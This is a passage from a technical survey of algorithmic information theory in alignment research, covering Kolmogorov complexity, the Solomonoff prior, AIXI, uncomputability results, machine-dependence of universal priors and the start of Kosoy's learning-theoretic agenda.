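# Algorithmic information theory in theoretical AI alignment research

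## Kolmogorov complexity, the Solomonoff prior and AIXI

Algorithmic information theory is the study of information and probability through the lengths of the programs that produce data. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded it independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted a general method of prediction, while Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in a single object. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's method with decision theory to define AIXI, an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment while acting in it for reward.

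A minority of alignment researchers work on mathematical theories of ideal agents, and several of those theories start from Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff's prior or AIXI. Some researchers use AIXI as their model of superintelligence, while others built rival theories because they thought it was the wrong model. No computer can run any of these ideals exactly, so their value lies in what people can prove about them. A proof in one research agenda helps another only where researchers in both use words such as "simple" and "universal" in the same sense, and checking that requires exact definitions.

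### Kolmogorov complexity

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is a minimal model of a computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can run any other Turing machine from a description of it, as a laptop with unlimited memory could. The theory takes one universal machine, U, as its reference and treats binary strings on U's input tape as programs.

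The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$. The usual version also requires that no valid program be the beginning of another, so that $U$ can detect where a program ends.

A 1,000-bit string that repeats the pattern 01 five hundred times can be printed by a short program. The program needs the pattern, a loop and the number 500, which takes nine bits in binary, so a few dozen bits may be enough on a reasonable machine. Raising the count to 500 million would add only about twenty bits. A string recording 1,000 coin flips is very unlikely to have a program even ten bits shorter than itself. There are fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand of the $2^{1000}$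 possible strings has such a program. For nearly all of them, the shortest program is little more than a print command followed by the string itself.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) draw the same contrast between a thousand 9s in a row and a random thousand-digit number. They point out that the phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short but fits a vast number of different numbers, so it does not describe any one of them, whereas a program has to produce the exact string.

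Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can also read y. If y has nothing to do with x, K(x|y) is about the same as K(x). But if y is a block of 1,000 coin flips and x is that block repeated a hundred times, K(x) is roughly 1,000 bits because the program has to contain the block, while K(x|y) is tiny because the program can copy the block from y. The drop from K(x) to K(x|y) measures how much information about x is in y.

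All of this depends on U. The invariance theorem limits how much. Let V be another universal machine. Because U is universal, some fixed string makes U behave as V does, in the way that an interpreter lets one programming language run another. Put that interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x and the result is a program for x on U. Hence

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

where c is the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the machines exchanged, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant, and the constant does not depend on x. For long strings this is a strong result. For a single short string it is weak: as Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge, for any string at all, someone can design a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. K is also uncomputable, although running more and more programs for longer and longer gives better and better upper estimates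 of it.

### The Solomonoff prior

Complexity becomes useful for prediction once it is converted into a prior probability. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example of why a predictor needs a prior. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the task is to predict what it returns for 0. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit the observations, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers. Most people would guess 0, because the function that returns its input looks simple. But the cubic $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$, taken modulo 19, fits just as well and gives 9. Choosing between them requires a preference that comes from outside the data. Past experience with other functions does not remove the difficulty, since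 learning which functions tend to turn up is a learning problem of the same form.

Solomonoff's answer was a preference for short programs. Let U read an endless series of fair coin flips as its program. The Solomonoff prior M(x), also called the universal prior, is the probability that the output begins with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star means that the output may continue after x, possibly forever. The sum runs over minimal programs, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) defines as those that U has read exactly to the end when it writes the last bit of x. Coin flips produce a given $\ell$-bit program with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so a 20-bit program contributes about one millionth, and each additional bit halves the contribution.

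Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same formula from a seemingly opposite principle, indifference. They give equal probability to every bit string of some large length $L$. A program that needs only $\ell$ bits leaves the other $L - \ell$ free, so $2^{L-\ell}$ of the strings begin with it, and its share of the total is $2^{-\ell}$. They regard this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. The derivation is correct, but it applies indifference to programs for a particular machine, and that machine's encoding determines which hypotheses have short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any probability distribution amounts to a preference for simplicity under a suitable code.

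The shortest program for x makes the largest single contribution to M(x), so M(x) is at least about $2^{-K(x)}$, and the negative logarithm of M(x) is usually a little smaller than K(x). Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by taking M(x1)/M(x) as the probability of a 1 after x. Programs whose output disagrees with x are excluded, and the rest keep their weights.

M's predictions can look odd. After n ones in a row, M assigns probability $2^{-K(n)}$ to a zero coming next, up to a constant factor. A zero is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because "print a million ones, then a zero" is a shorter program than the equivalent for 982,093. Both probabilities are very small, and Rathmanner and Hutter note that the sum of the probabilities of a zero over all n is finite.

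M falls slightly short of being a probability distribution. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else. They count toward M(x) but toward neither M(x0) nor M(x1), and so

$$M(x) \ge M(x0) + M(x1)$$

with some probability missing. A function with this property is a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a very simple one: assign 1 to the empty string and $2^{-n-1}$ to every other string of length n. Half of the probability vanishes before the first bit, after which the other half behaves like a fair coin. Wyeth and Hutter call the missing amount the semimeasure loss. Nobody can get rid of it by discarding the defective programs, because no algorithm can determine which programs will keep printing. Whether the loss stands for a chance that the sequence ends or for plain ignorance about how it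 goes on is a matter of interpretation, and agents that rely on M may act differently depending on the answer.

### Dominance and the bound on prediction loss

M has a second description. Up to a constant factor it equals

$$\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x)$$

where $\nu$ ranges over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, meaning those whose values a program can approach from below without ever establishing how close it has come. This is a Bayesian mixture: every hypothesis has a prior weight, and a hypothesis that takes k bits to specify has weight $2^{-k}$. The class contains every computable probability distribution, and M itself belongs to it.

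The property that makes M universal is dominance. P dominates Q if P is never smaller than Q by more than a fixed constant factor. M dominates every computable distribution, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $\mu$ be a computable distribution and let T be a machine that turns coin flips into a sample from $\mu$. Suppose the description of T takes 1,000 bits. When U reads coin flips, the first 1,000 of them match that description with probability $2^{-1000}$. If they do, U goes on to behave exactly as T would, and the remaining flips serve as T's randomness. Therefore, for every string x,

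$$M(x) \ge 2^{-1000} \mu(x)$$

The factor is extremely small, but it stays the same however long x becomes, and this is enough to bound M's losses. Score a predictor by logarithmic loss: if it gave probability p to the bit that then occurred, it loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Certainty in the right answer costs nothing, an even guess costs one bit, and a probability of 1 percent costs more than six. Probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add, and the total loss of $\mu$ on x is $-\log_2 \mu(x)$. Subtracting one total from the other gives

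$$\text{loss}(M, x) - \text{loss}(\mu, x) = \log_2 \frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)} \le 1000$$

M's total loss can exceed that of a predictor with a 1,000-bit description by at most about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence. The figure is approximate because changing the reference machine shifts it by a constant. Over a million predictions, the difference averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per prediction. If the predictor predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, its loss is zero, so M's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits. Each time M gives the correct bit a probability below one half, its loss grows by more than one bit, so this can happen fewer than about 1,000 times. On short data the bound may be uninformative. For a predictor whose code fills a megabyte, the bound is about eight million bits, which is no restriction when the data are only a few thousand bits long.

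This argument holds wherever x came from, even if an adversary picked it. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem instead assumes that a computable distribution $\mu$ generates the data. It shows that the expected squared difference between the probabilities that M and $\mu$ give to the next symbol, summed over all time steps, is at most $K(\mu) \ln 2$ plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, its terms must shrink toward zero, so M's predictions converge on the true probabilities.

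Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes universally reliable prediction methods from universally optimal ones. A universally reliable method does nearly as well as someone who knew the mechanism producing the data, whatever that mechanism is. A universally optimal method does nearly as well as any other prediction method, whatever the data. Solomonoff's theorem is a reliability result and assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. The 1,000-bit bound is an optimality result relative to rivals in the mixture, and it doesn't require realizability. A critic who finds realizability absurd for an agent smaller than its world can therefore reject the reliability result and still accept the optimality result.

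Ebtekar and colleagues tighten the optimality result and clarify the role of the 1,000 bits. They show that a rival's advantage over the universal predictor M is at most the information that the rival's code holds about the data, up to a constant, so a rival can win by a large margin only if much of the answer is built into it. Code length alone can greatly overstate this advantage. For example, a randomized algorithm supplied with endless random bits has an infinitely long description, but it gains almost no advantage if neither the algorithm nor the bits are related to the data. They also let the universal machine consult background knowledge, which removes the advantage that a specialized rival would get from facts already available to everyone.

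### AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents AIXI as a combination of two theories that each solve half of the problem of acting well. Sequential decision theory determines the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities of its environment. Solomonoff induction makes predictions when those probabilities are unknown, but the predictor has no effect on what it predicts.

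The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a number $r_k$, the reward. In a game of chess the reward might be 0 until the end and then +1 or −1. The interaction lasts m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

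The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here q is a program that simulates an environment, taking the agent's actions as input and outputting observations and rewards. The last sum adds the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that reproduce the history so far and then continue with one particular sequence of observations and rewards. The formula multiplies this combined weight by the total reward in that continuation. The remaining sums average over everything the agent might perceive, and each "max" picks the best action at its stage. Sums and maxima alternate because a later action may depend on what the agent has seen by then. Learning needs no separate rule because programs that contradict the history drop out of the last sum.

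Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs still fit the history, one of 100 bits and one of 103. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer. Pressing the left button would bring a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and 0 otherwise. Pressing the right button would bring a reward of 10 if the longer program is right and 0 otherwise. The weighted totals are 8 for the left button and 10 for the right. AIXI therefore presses the right button, even though the longer program has a probability of only 1/9, because the reward at stake under that program is larger.

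The weights in the last sum form an interactive counterpart of M. It assigns probabilities to perceptions given actions, and it too is a semimeasure, for the same reason: some environment programs stop responding. Dominance survives the change. For normalized mixtures over a finite number of cycles, Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives the inequality

$$P_\xi^\pi \ge w_\mu P_\mu^\pi$$

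Here $\pi$ is any policy, or rule for choosing actions. The left side is the probability of a history under the mixture, and the right side is its probability in the true environment $\mu$, multiplied by that environment's prior weight $w_\mu$. Solomonoff's bound follows as before, so the agent's predictions become accurate along the histories that its own actions produce. The bound implies nothing about actions the agent never tries, and many objections to AIXI start from this limitation.

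Hutter's results about AIXI's actions are weaker than Solomonoff's results about M's predictions. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. A variant of AIXI eventually gets as much reward as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter expects stronger results to hold, but says the hard part is finding demanding notions of optimality that some agent can still satisfy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) nevertheless calls the AIXI framework the best current understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit, but notes that AIXI is uncomputable and therefore not in the class of computable environments it considers.

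### The agendas

Universal artificial intelligence is the theory of AIXI and related agents. Hutter began it in 2000, and Cole Wyeth, Michael Cohen and others now apply it to safety. The essay series *AIXI Agent foundations* makes the most ambitious case for the theory, arguing that it should be a central paradigm for research on the foundations of agency and that people should state AIXI's alleged limitations rigorously within it. AIXI Labs, a London non-profit founded by Wyeth, with Hutter as research director, tries to extend results about AIXI to agents built on language models.

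In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined the logical inductor, a computable process that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and improves them over time. No efficient trader can exploit these probabilities.

Kosoy set out the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and later developed infra-Bayesianism, its theory of belief and decision, with Alexander Appel. Kosoy's 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes a hypothetical alignment protocol based on a physicalist version of that theory.

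John Wentworth and David Lorell have published work on natural latents since 2023. A natural latent is a summary of several pieces of data that holds all the information they share, and only information present in every one. Wentworth and Lorell hope to use natural latents to show when two minds with different internal models must still have concepts in common.

These agendas use mathematics for different purposes. According to *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, the study of AIXI encourages people to treat an agent's world model as a black box that yields predictions, partly because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program does. Research on natural latents aims to find the concepts inside the world model. A definition that suits one purpose may be useless for the other, even if both agendas use Kolmogorov complexity.

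### Three grades of sharing

The weakest connection between two agendas is a shared word, such as "simplicity". A statistician may call a model simple if it has few parameters, while in algorithmic information theory a string is simple if a short program outputs it. Until someone relates parameter count to program length, results about one don't carry over to the other. Looser borrowings from the theory are also weak connections. *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory* collects lessons that, as its author admits, are often frames the theory suggests rather than translations of its theorems. One lesson is that building a strong predictive model is easier than understanding its ontology, its inventory of what exists. That may well be true, but no theorem about the Solomonoff prior M establishes it.

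Two agendas are more closely connected when they use the same definition, even under different names. Wyeth and Hutter show that a semimeasure can represent a credal set, a set of probability distributions that expresses a belief no single distribution captures. The set consists of all the distributions that assign every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy work with models that assign each decision a convex set of distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. Wyeth and Hutter's set is also convex, so the two groups are working with the same kind of object, though they started from different problems, and can compare their results in detail. A theorem will still not carry over if it relies on a decision rule or a class of hypotheses that only one group accepts.

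The closest connection is a transferable theorem: a result about the shared object that changes what another agenda can claim. Troiani and Murfet supply an example from outside the agendas above. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe founded and which some alignment researchers use to study neural networks, has its own measure of a model's simplicity, the learning coefficient $\lambda$. In well-behaved models $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. Troiani and Murfet construct a machine that uses coin flips to pick a region of the model's parameter space, narrows the region as it goes, and prints data drawn from the model at the region's center. They prove that the probability of any data under this machine is within a factor of about 5 of the probability that Bayesian learning with the model would assign. The machine has a fixed finite description, so M dominates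 it. For n independent samples $X^n$ from the true distribution, under Watanabe's conditions, it follows that

$$-\log M(X^n) \le n L_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1) \log\log n + O(1)$$

The term $n L_n(w_0)$ is the loss of the best parameter setting on the data, and m is a whole number paired with $\lambda$ (not AIXI's lifetime). The last term stays bounded in probability as n grows.

This result connects the two theories' notions of simplicity, which previously shared only a name. A researcher who measures a small learning coefficient can now claim that the Solomonoff predictor will also have little extra loss from not knowing the parameters in advance. But a large learning coefficient is not evidence that the data are complex in Kolmogorov's sense. For example, a model of fair-coin data whose one unknown parameter is the coin's bias has a learning coefficient of one half, so the bound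 allows an extra loss that grows with the logarithm of n. However, M also contains the hypothesis "a fair coin", which has a very short program, so by dominance M's extra loss on such data never exceeds a small constant.

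## What an uncomputable ideal can be a standard for

The bounds on M's loss apply to a predictor that no computer can run, and AIXI is an agent that nobody can build. Supporters answer that real systems can approach these ideals and that the choice of universal machine makes little difference to the ideals. Both answers are partly right about prediction but much weaker for an agent that acts.

### Why no program computes K or M

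The proof that K is uncomputable turns a puzzle about language, the Berry paradox, into a program. "The smallest number that nobody can name in under twelve words" is a phrase of eleven words, yet it seems to name that very number. Suppose a program could compute K(x) for every string x. A programmer could add a loop that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose complexity is above one million bits. Such a string exists, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. The resulting program consists of the program for K, the loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. If it is 10,000 bits long, it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. A longer program for K doesn't avoid this, because the threshold can be raised to a trillion by adding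 only about twenty bits.

M is uncomputable too, but a program can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever a program p prints x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x).

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, prove that no program can compute M by constructing a sequence that M predicts badly. At each step they choose a next bit to which M gives a probability of at most one half, so M gives the first t bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. If M were computable, the sequence would be too. By dominance, M would then give every prefix of the sequence at least some fixed positive probability, which is impossible once t is large enough.

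Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because a prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts keep rising as more programs are found. Suppose the programs found so far give x a weight of 4 and x1 a weight of 3, in some small unit. The estimated probability of a 1 is 3/4. Then a program of weight 2 prints x0, and the estimate drops to 3/6. Later another program of weight 2 prints x1, and the estimate rises to 5/8. Such functions are called limit computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

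Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no algorithm can approximate M's predictions from below. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence by adding ones until the rising estimate for another 1 passes one half, then adding a 0, and repeating. The estimate must eventually pass one half because M learns to predict a continuing run of ones. Each step is a finite search, so the whole sequence is computable and M should learn to predict it. But M gives each of the infinitely many zeros a probability below one half.

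### How far out of reach AIXI is

Logicians rank uncomputable problems in the arithmetical hierarchy. Its lowest level, $\Delta_1$, contains what ordinary programs can compute, and $\Delta_2$ contains what they can compute in the limit. To solve a problem in $\Delta_3$ in the limit, a program may also need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. Leike and Hutter give the following upper bounds, where an agent is ε-optimal if its expected reward always comes within ε of the best possible.

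| Agent | Optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |
| Knows its environment, which is only lower semicomputable | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AIXI | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| BayesExp, which adds exploration to AIXI | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |

The two columns differ because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, estimates of their values can agree to a thousand decimal places without proving that they are equal. An agent that accepts a shortfall of ε doesn't need to know whether they are equal. Under Hutter's earlier definition of value, which counted reward only from futures in which the environment never stops responding, both of AIXI's entries are one level higher.

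The lower bounds are less complete. Leike and Hutter prove that in some environments, exactly optimal behavior is not limit computable for an agent that knows its environment. For AIXI they list a weaker result, that on some universal machines even an ε-optimal AIXI could solve the halting problem. They also prove that AIXI is uncomputable on every machine. Their proof uses an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives the maximum reward forever after the agent first does something else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so AIXI would give it some weight. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from continuing to follow its policy, and even a small weight on this environment would then make a different action look better. AIXI would therefore depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

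### What an approximation keeps

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent is useless unless an ordinary Turing machine can approximate it, so they require limit computability, which ε-optimal AIXI satisfies. Sterkenburg doubts that satisfying this requirement achieves much. A forecaster must give a probability before the next bit arrives, and so must stop refining the estimate at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence. If no computable rule does, no computer can carry out the method.

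The objection applies to a common way of linking the theory to current systems. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) relies on the fact that computable functions can approximate M increasingly well. But a language model outputs conditional probabilities, and approximations of those can get worse before they get better.

Someone might instead train a predictor until its loss is close to the ideal's. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what such a predictor inherits. Let $\eta$ be its excess expected loss, in bits, on sequences drawn from the universal mixture. In an environment $\mu$, its total squared prediction error is at most of the order of

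$$K(\mu) + \eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$$

The first term is Solomonoff's bound and the second is the loss added by approximation. The added loss can be that large for infinitely many environments. Li and Teng show this by placing bad predictions after a rare opening. Suppose an opening has a probability of $2^{-30}$ under the mixture. A predictor can replace its next 1,000 predictions along one continuation with coin flips, adding at most 1,000 × $2^{-30}$, or about a millionth of a bit, to its expected loss. Sampling sequences from the mixture would reveal the fault about once in a billion draws. But in an environment that always produces this opening and continuation, the predictor makes all 1,000 of those predictions by coin flip.

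Li and Teng also prove that the extra error, averaged over environments according to their prior weights, is only of order $\eta$. But those weights come from a particular universal machine. If another machine's weights exceed them by at most a factor of $C$, the bound on the average under the new weights is of order $\log C + C\eta$. Switching to a machine that requires a 100-bit interpreter can make $C$ as large as about $2^{100}$, and then the bound is informative only if $\eta$ is extremely small.

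Proofs about AIXI face a similar difficulty. A commenter on Wyeth's essay *responses to all criticisms of aixi* pointed out that proofs about one approximation would need further theorems before they applied to another, and Wyeth called the comment a good point. The commenter also argued that uncomputability puts a contradiction into every proof about AIXI. This is mistaken, because mathematicians routinely prove consistent theorems about uncomputable functions.

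### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's theory has two well-known problems: it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, and it is uncomputable. Each problem has a standard reply, but Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the replies undermine each other.

1. Different universal machines give different Solomonoff priors, and these can disagree on any finite amount of data. After a long run of zeros, one prior predicts another zero, while a prior built on a contrived machine predicts a one.
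2. The convergence reply is that the disagreement fades. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so by a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins their predictions merge with probability one as data accumulate.
3. No Solomonoff prior is computable. The approximation reply is that people and machines can use computable approximations.
4. Every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 with the kind of defeating sequence described above for M.
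5. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences. Neither then dominates the other, and the theorem about merging no longer applies.

The guarantee of convergence therefore holds only for a prior that nobody can use, and a defender who relies on approximations loses it.

For example, suppose predictor A treats every sequence as flips of a fair coin, while predictor B gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. After twenty zeros, B puts the chance of another zero above 99.9999 percent, but A always puts it at 50 percent. Sterkenburg points out that even a predictor like A can count as an approximation of M, because for any computable predictor, someone can choose a universal machine and a cutoff on computation under which it does.

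A defender could require all acceptable approximations to agree about which events have probability zero. Neth replies that this would rule out some computable sequences before any data arrive, which the Solomonoff prior was designed to avoid. Another defense treats M as one's real prior and the approximations only as tools for calculation. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since its behavior will fit some computable one. Whether it can depends on what it means to have a prior, which Neth leaves open.

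The dilemma is sound, but it shows only that approximations need not converge and leaves open how often sensible ones fail to. It also doesn't affect theorems about M itself, so a researcher who proves something about M can ignore the dilemma until they apply the result to a real system.

### Which prior is universal

Sterkenburg questions whether the prior should be called universal. Putnam required a universal method to find every pattern that a computable method could find, and to be computable itself. His argument shows that no method does both. Solomonoff's approach, as Leonid Levin later made it precise, seems to avoid this result by enlarging the class of hypotheses from computable distributions to lower semicomputable semimeasures. M belongs to this larger class and dominates everything in it. But M's predictions are not semicomputable, so the predictor is still more powerful than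 the methods it was meant to represent. If we move up to limit-computable predictors, Putnam's argument applies again, now with a halting oracle.

Sterkenburg adds that if computability is not required, it is simpler to mix all computable probability distributions directly. The mixture is a probability distribution with no missing probability, and it also converges to the truth whenever a computable distribution generates the data. Sterkenburg thinks that using M as a "gold standard" for real methods, in Solomonoff's phrase, amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

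This argument is persuasive against the claim that M is a guide to how people should predict. M can still be a standard, because a standard need not belong to the class it measures. No computable predictor can beat M by more than a constant, even though nobody can run M.

The phrase "the universal prior" also covers several objects. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, compare three common definitions:

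- a Solomonoff prior, which is M for some universal machine;
- a universal mixture, a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with positive weights that are themselves lower semicomputable;
- a universally dominant semimeasure, any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others.

Wood and colleagues prove that Solomonoff priors and universal mixtures are exactly the same class, not just equal up to a constant factor, apart from a technicality about the empty string. Every universal mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, so choosing prior weights is equivalent to choosing a machine.

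The class of universally dominant semimeasures is strictly larger than the class of Solomonoff priors. Every Solomonoff prior loses some probability at every step, and after n bits the lost fraction is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. Wood and colleagues change a dominant semimeasure so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability one half each, and no probability is lost at that step. The result is still dominant, since the change weakens the dominance by only a constant factor, but no universal machine produces it. Theorems that use only dominance, such as the bound on M's loss, hold for all three definitions, but those that depend on the missing probability may not.

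Two other variants are further from being computable. Normalized M spreads the missing probability over the possible next bits. It makes equally good predictions, but a program can approximate it only in the limit, no longer from below. The other variant keeps only the programs that print forever, and Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which this variant is not even limit computable.

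Defenders have several answers to the remaining freedom in choosing a machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a statement as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that everyone agree on one simple reference machine as a Schelling point, an option people settle on because they expect others to. Individuals could still write programs in their favorite languages by counting the interpreters as background knowledge. Another idea is to average over all universal machines, but *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that this yields the same class of priors as before. Averaging requires choosing weights, which reintroduces the same freedom.

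### A hundred bits of bias

The invariance theorem keeps K's dependence on the machine within a constant. The Legg-Hutter intelligence measure, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, has no comparable protection. It scores a policy $\pi$ by its average performance over all environments in AIXI's class, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment $\nu$, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward that $\pi$ earns there, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition if the agent and the measure use the same machine.

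Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any given AIXI, some machine yields a measure on which that AIXI scores arbitrarily close to 0 while the best score is close to 1. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some machine yields a measure that ranks it arbitrarily close to the top. Dominance still guarantees that if changing the machine shrinks no weight by more than a factor of $2^{100}$, a policy's new score is at least $2^{-100}$ times its old one. But scores never exceed 1, so this rules out almost nothing. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the lack of a useful bound as a major limitation of the measure.

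The difference between predicting and acting is easiest to see with a single biased machine. Let $\xi$ be AIXI's usual mixture, and suppose that an agent using it would begin by pressing the left button. Let $\nu$ be an environment in which pressing left first brings a reward of 0 forever and pressing right first brings a reward of 1 forever. A new machine can give the mixture

$$\xi' = (1 - 2^{-100})\,\nu + 2^{-100}\,\xi$$

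The mixture $\xi'$ is still universal, and every hypothesis in $\xi$ keeps at least $2^{-100}$ of its old weight. A predictor that uses $\xi'$ therefore loses at most 100 bits more than one that uses $\xi$, over any length of time. The first observation that contradicts $\nu$ removes it completely, and the two predictors agree from then on.

An agent that uses $\xi'$ presses the right button, because it expects a reward of almost 1 from the right and almost 0 from the left. Suppose the right button actually gives 0 forever and the left would have given 1 forever. The first reward refutes $\nu$, and the agent soon predicts its endless zeros very well. Its total prediction loss stays within the bound, but it has lost every reward it could have had, and no later action can recover them. Far fewer than 100 bits can cause such a mistake. When two actions have almost equal value under the original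 mixture, a tiny shift in the weights is enough to change which one the agent chooses.

An imaginary danger can also lock AIXI into a bad policy. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior, which gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed computable policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. While the agent follows the policy, it never sees evidence against this danger, so it deviates only if it expects the policy to earn less than some small threshold. With a threshold of a thousandth of the maximum reward, the universal machine that defines this prior needs only about ten extra bits to run programs written for the original machine. If the task is to predict bits, with a reward for each correct answer, and the fixed policy gets one bit in three right, AIXI will keep following that policy even though random guessing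 would get half right.

Such machines look unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by letting universal machines simulate each other at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, but this process has no stable distribution over machines. Requiring short interpreters to and from a reference machine limits the bias, but the result then depends on the choice of reference machine. Agreeing on one simple machine, as Ebtekar and colleagues propose, makes the constants in prediction bounds small, but it does not show that the machine's prior is right about an irreversible choice.

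Few useful results about agents hold for every machine. AIXI's Pareto optimality does, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. BayesExp has a more substantial guarantee that, on any machine, the average gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to zero. To achieve this, it has to explore even when it believes that exploring is very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the guarantee by entering a trap, because the best value still available there may be close to zero.

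## AIXI as the agent that other theories start from

Kosoy derives the foundational problems of the learning-theoretic agenda from AIXI's defects. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe AIXI to explain what a theory of agents inside the world would have to do differently. Wyeth wants researchers to keep AIXI and repair it. All of them define their work by reference to AIXI, but whether a theorem about AIXI limits what a rival theory can achieve depends on which of AIXI's features that theory keeps.

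### Kosoy's five problems

The five problems in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* are gaps in what people understand about AIXI-like agents and weaknesses in AIXI itself.

The first problem with AIXI is that it needs unlimited computation. Restricting the prior to programs that run within some time limit usually gives an agent that is computable but still far too slow. Efficient algorithms exist for some much smaller hypothesis classes, such as Markov decision processes with few states, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. But these classes are too limited to describe the real world, usually include no preference for simplicity, and exclude irreversible mistakes. When mistakes can be irreversible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are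 quick to check.

The next problem Kosoy raises is that AIXI does well on average over its prior, while people live in one particular world. Learning theorists usually ask for a regret bound, a limit on how much reward an agent loses compared with one that knew its environment from the start. No agent has a useful regret bound over all computable environments. Suppose an agent's first press, of button A or button B, fixes its reward forever. In one environment A gives 1 and B gives 0, and in another the rewards are reversed. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so in at least one of the two environments it loses at least half of the available reward on average.

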